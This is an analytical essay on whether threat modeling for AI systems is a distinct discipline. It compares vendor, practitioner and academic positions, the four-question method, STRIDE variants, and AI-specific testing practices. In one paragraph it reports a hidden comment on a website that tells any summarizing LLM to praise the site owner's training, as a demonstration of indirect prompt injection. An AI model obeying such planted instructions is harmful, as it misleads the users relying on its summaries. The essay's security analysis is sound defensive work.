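The evidence is too thin to settle whether AI systems need their own threat modeling practice. Microsoft writes that threat modeling "must be adapted to a fundamentally different risk profile" and supports this with a table that compares traditional systems with AI systems. According to the table, traditional systems follow set rules and the harm from their outputs is limited to downtime, unauthorized access and corrupted data, while AI systems learn from data, behave less predictably, and can produce biased or false content.

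The table exaggerates the contrast. Conventional software can cause more than downtime, since a medical pump that delivers ten times the right dose can harm a patient. The order desk's model learned from data during training, but it doesn't change with each customer's email. Its behavior changes when the provider replaces the model or someone edits the prompt, much as a conventional program's does after an update. The entries about biased and false content do describe a real difference, because the parser could only fill in a template.

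Shostack holds that the four questions still work and that ordinary data flow diagrams can show LLMs without new symbols. The redrawn order desk diagram supports his point about symbols, because it needed only more circles and arrows. The original diagram hid the place where emails and instructions meet, which supports Microsoft's advice about where to look. Shostack grants that problems with LLMs "seem to be inherent" and that the best available defenses are "probabilistic, rather than reliable". This is a considerable concession, because in 2020 he was unsure whether machine learning required a new view of trust boundaries.

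His colleagues take a middle position. In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack describes two camps among security practitioners. One believes AI security is traditional security applied to a new kind of program, and the other believes it needs entirely new frameworks. He thinks the truth is between them. Dandy writes that nobody can threat model an LLM the same way as a traditional database, but that the four questions still organize the work.

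The two companies disagree more about how new the work is than about what a team should do. Both want to adapt existing threat modeling practice and start by working out what the system is and what could go wrong with it.

Each also has something to sell. Microsoft's post ends by directing readers to its security products, and the company gains if customers consider AI risks new but manageable. Novack's post announces a course that he helped design, and Dandy's promotes the second edition of Shostack's book, which has two new chapters on AI. PHANTOM-B is free, although a partner company sells the wallet cards. A business that has taught threat modeling for years benefits most if the old skills remain valuable and customers still need a new course. Shostack's website also contains a hidden comment with instructions for any LLM that summarizes the page to praise his training, which he uses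 as an example of indirect prompt injection.

Academic researchers have an incentive too, since a paper that introduces a method is easier to publish if the existing one looks inadequate. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, Bandara and colleagues, and Zambare and colleagues all begin by criticizing traditional frameworks, but none reports running STRIDE on the system in question. These incentives are a reason to ask for better evidence than the field has so far, though they don't make any claim false.

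### Four criteria for a separate discipline

No authority decides when a practice becomes a separate discipline, but it would be reasonable to call threat modeling for AI one if it had its own object of study, its own methods, expertise that other threat modelers lack, and evidence of better results. Safety engineering clearly meets the first three criteria when compared with security, because it studies hazards, uses methods such as STPA, and trains its own specialists.

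The object of study is partly new, because no one can read an LLM's behavior from its code, and conventional programs have no equivalent of a prompt that mixes instructions with a stranger's email. But LLMs are usually a small part of a larger system. By the researchers' count, seven of the ten processes in the company's mail system don't use an LLM, and the order desk's largest possible losses come from a database query and a payment. The case for a separate object of study is stronger for companies that train models, because they have to protect training data, model parameters and test results. Such assets make up much of Intel's list, while PHANTOM-B deliberately excludes those companies.

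The named methods for AI systems are mostly variants of the traditional method. They combine a diagram with a list of threats, and STRIDE already has variants for cars, industrial control systems and connected devices that aren't considered separate disciplines. The more distinctive techniques are for testing: using attacks that adapt to the defense, measuring success rates per attempt and per scenario, and retesting after every model change. These techniques mainly help a team answer "Did we do a good job?" and don't replace the search for threats.

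Supporters of a separate discipline have a stronger case on expertise. Shostack conceded in 2020 that analysts using STRIDE would probably not discover attacks on machine learning without special training. Novack's course teaches how data pipelines and model training work before it mentions any threats. A developer surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own." However, Microsoft insists that AI threat modeling "is not a specialized activity reserved for security teams", which weakens this case. It's also unclear how much training people need. If a two-page handout is enough, AI is a topic within threat modeling. There is room for specialists if learning to attack a model well takes years, though they might be testers rather than threat modelers.

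Advocates of new methods have no good evidence that human teams find more threats with them, and their critics have none that plain STRIDE is enough. A team that has to choose now can at least compare the work involved. PHANTOM-B adds eight questions about the parts of an existing diagram that contain an LLM, while ThreatFinderAI requires a second diagram with its own symbols.
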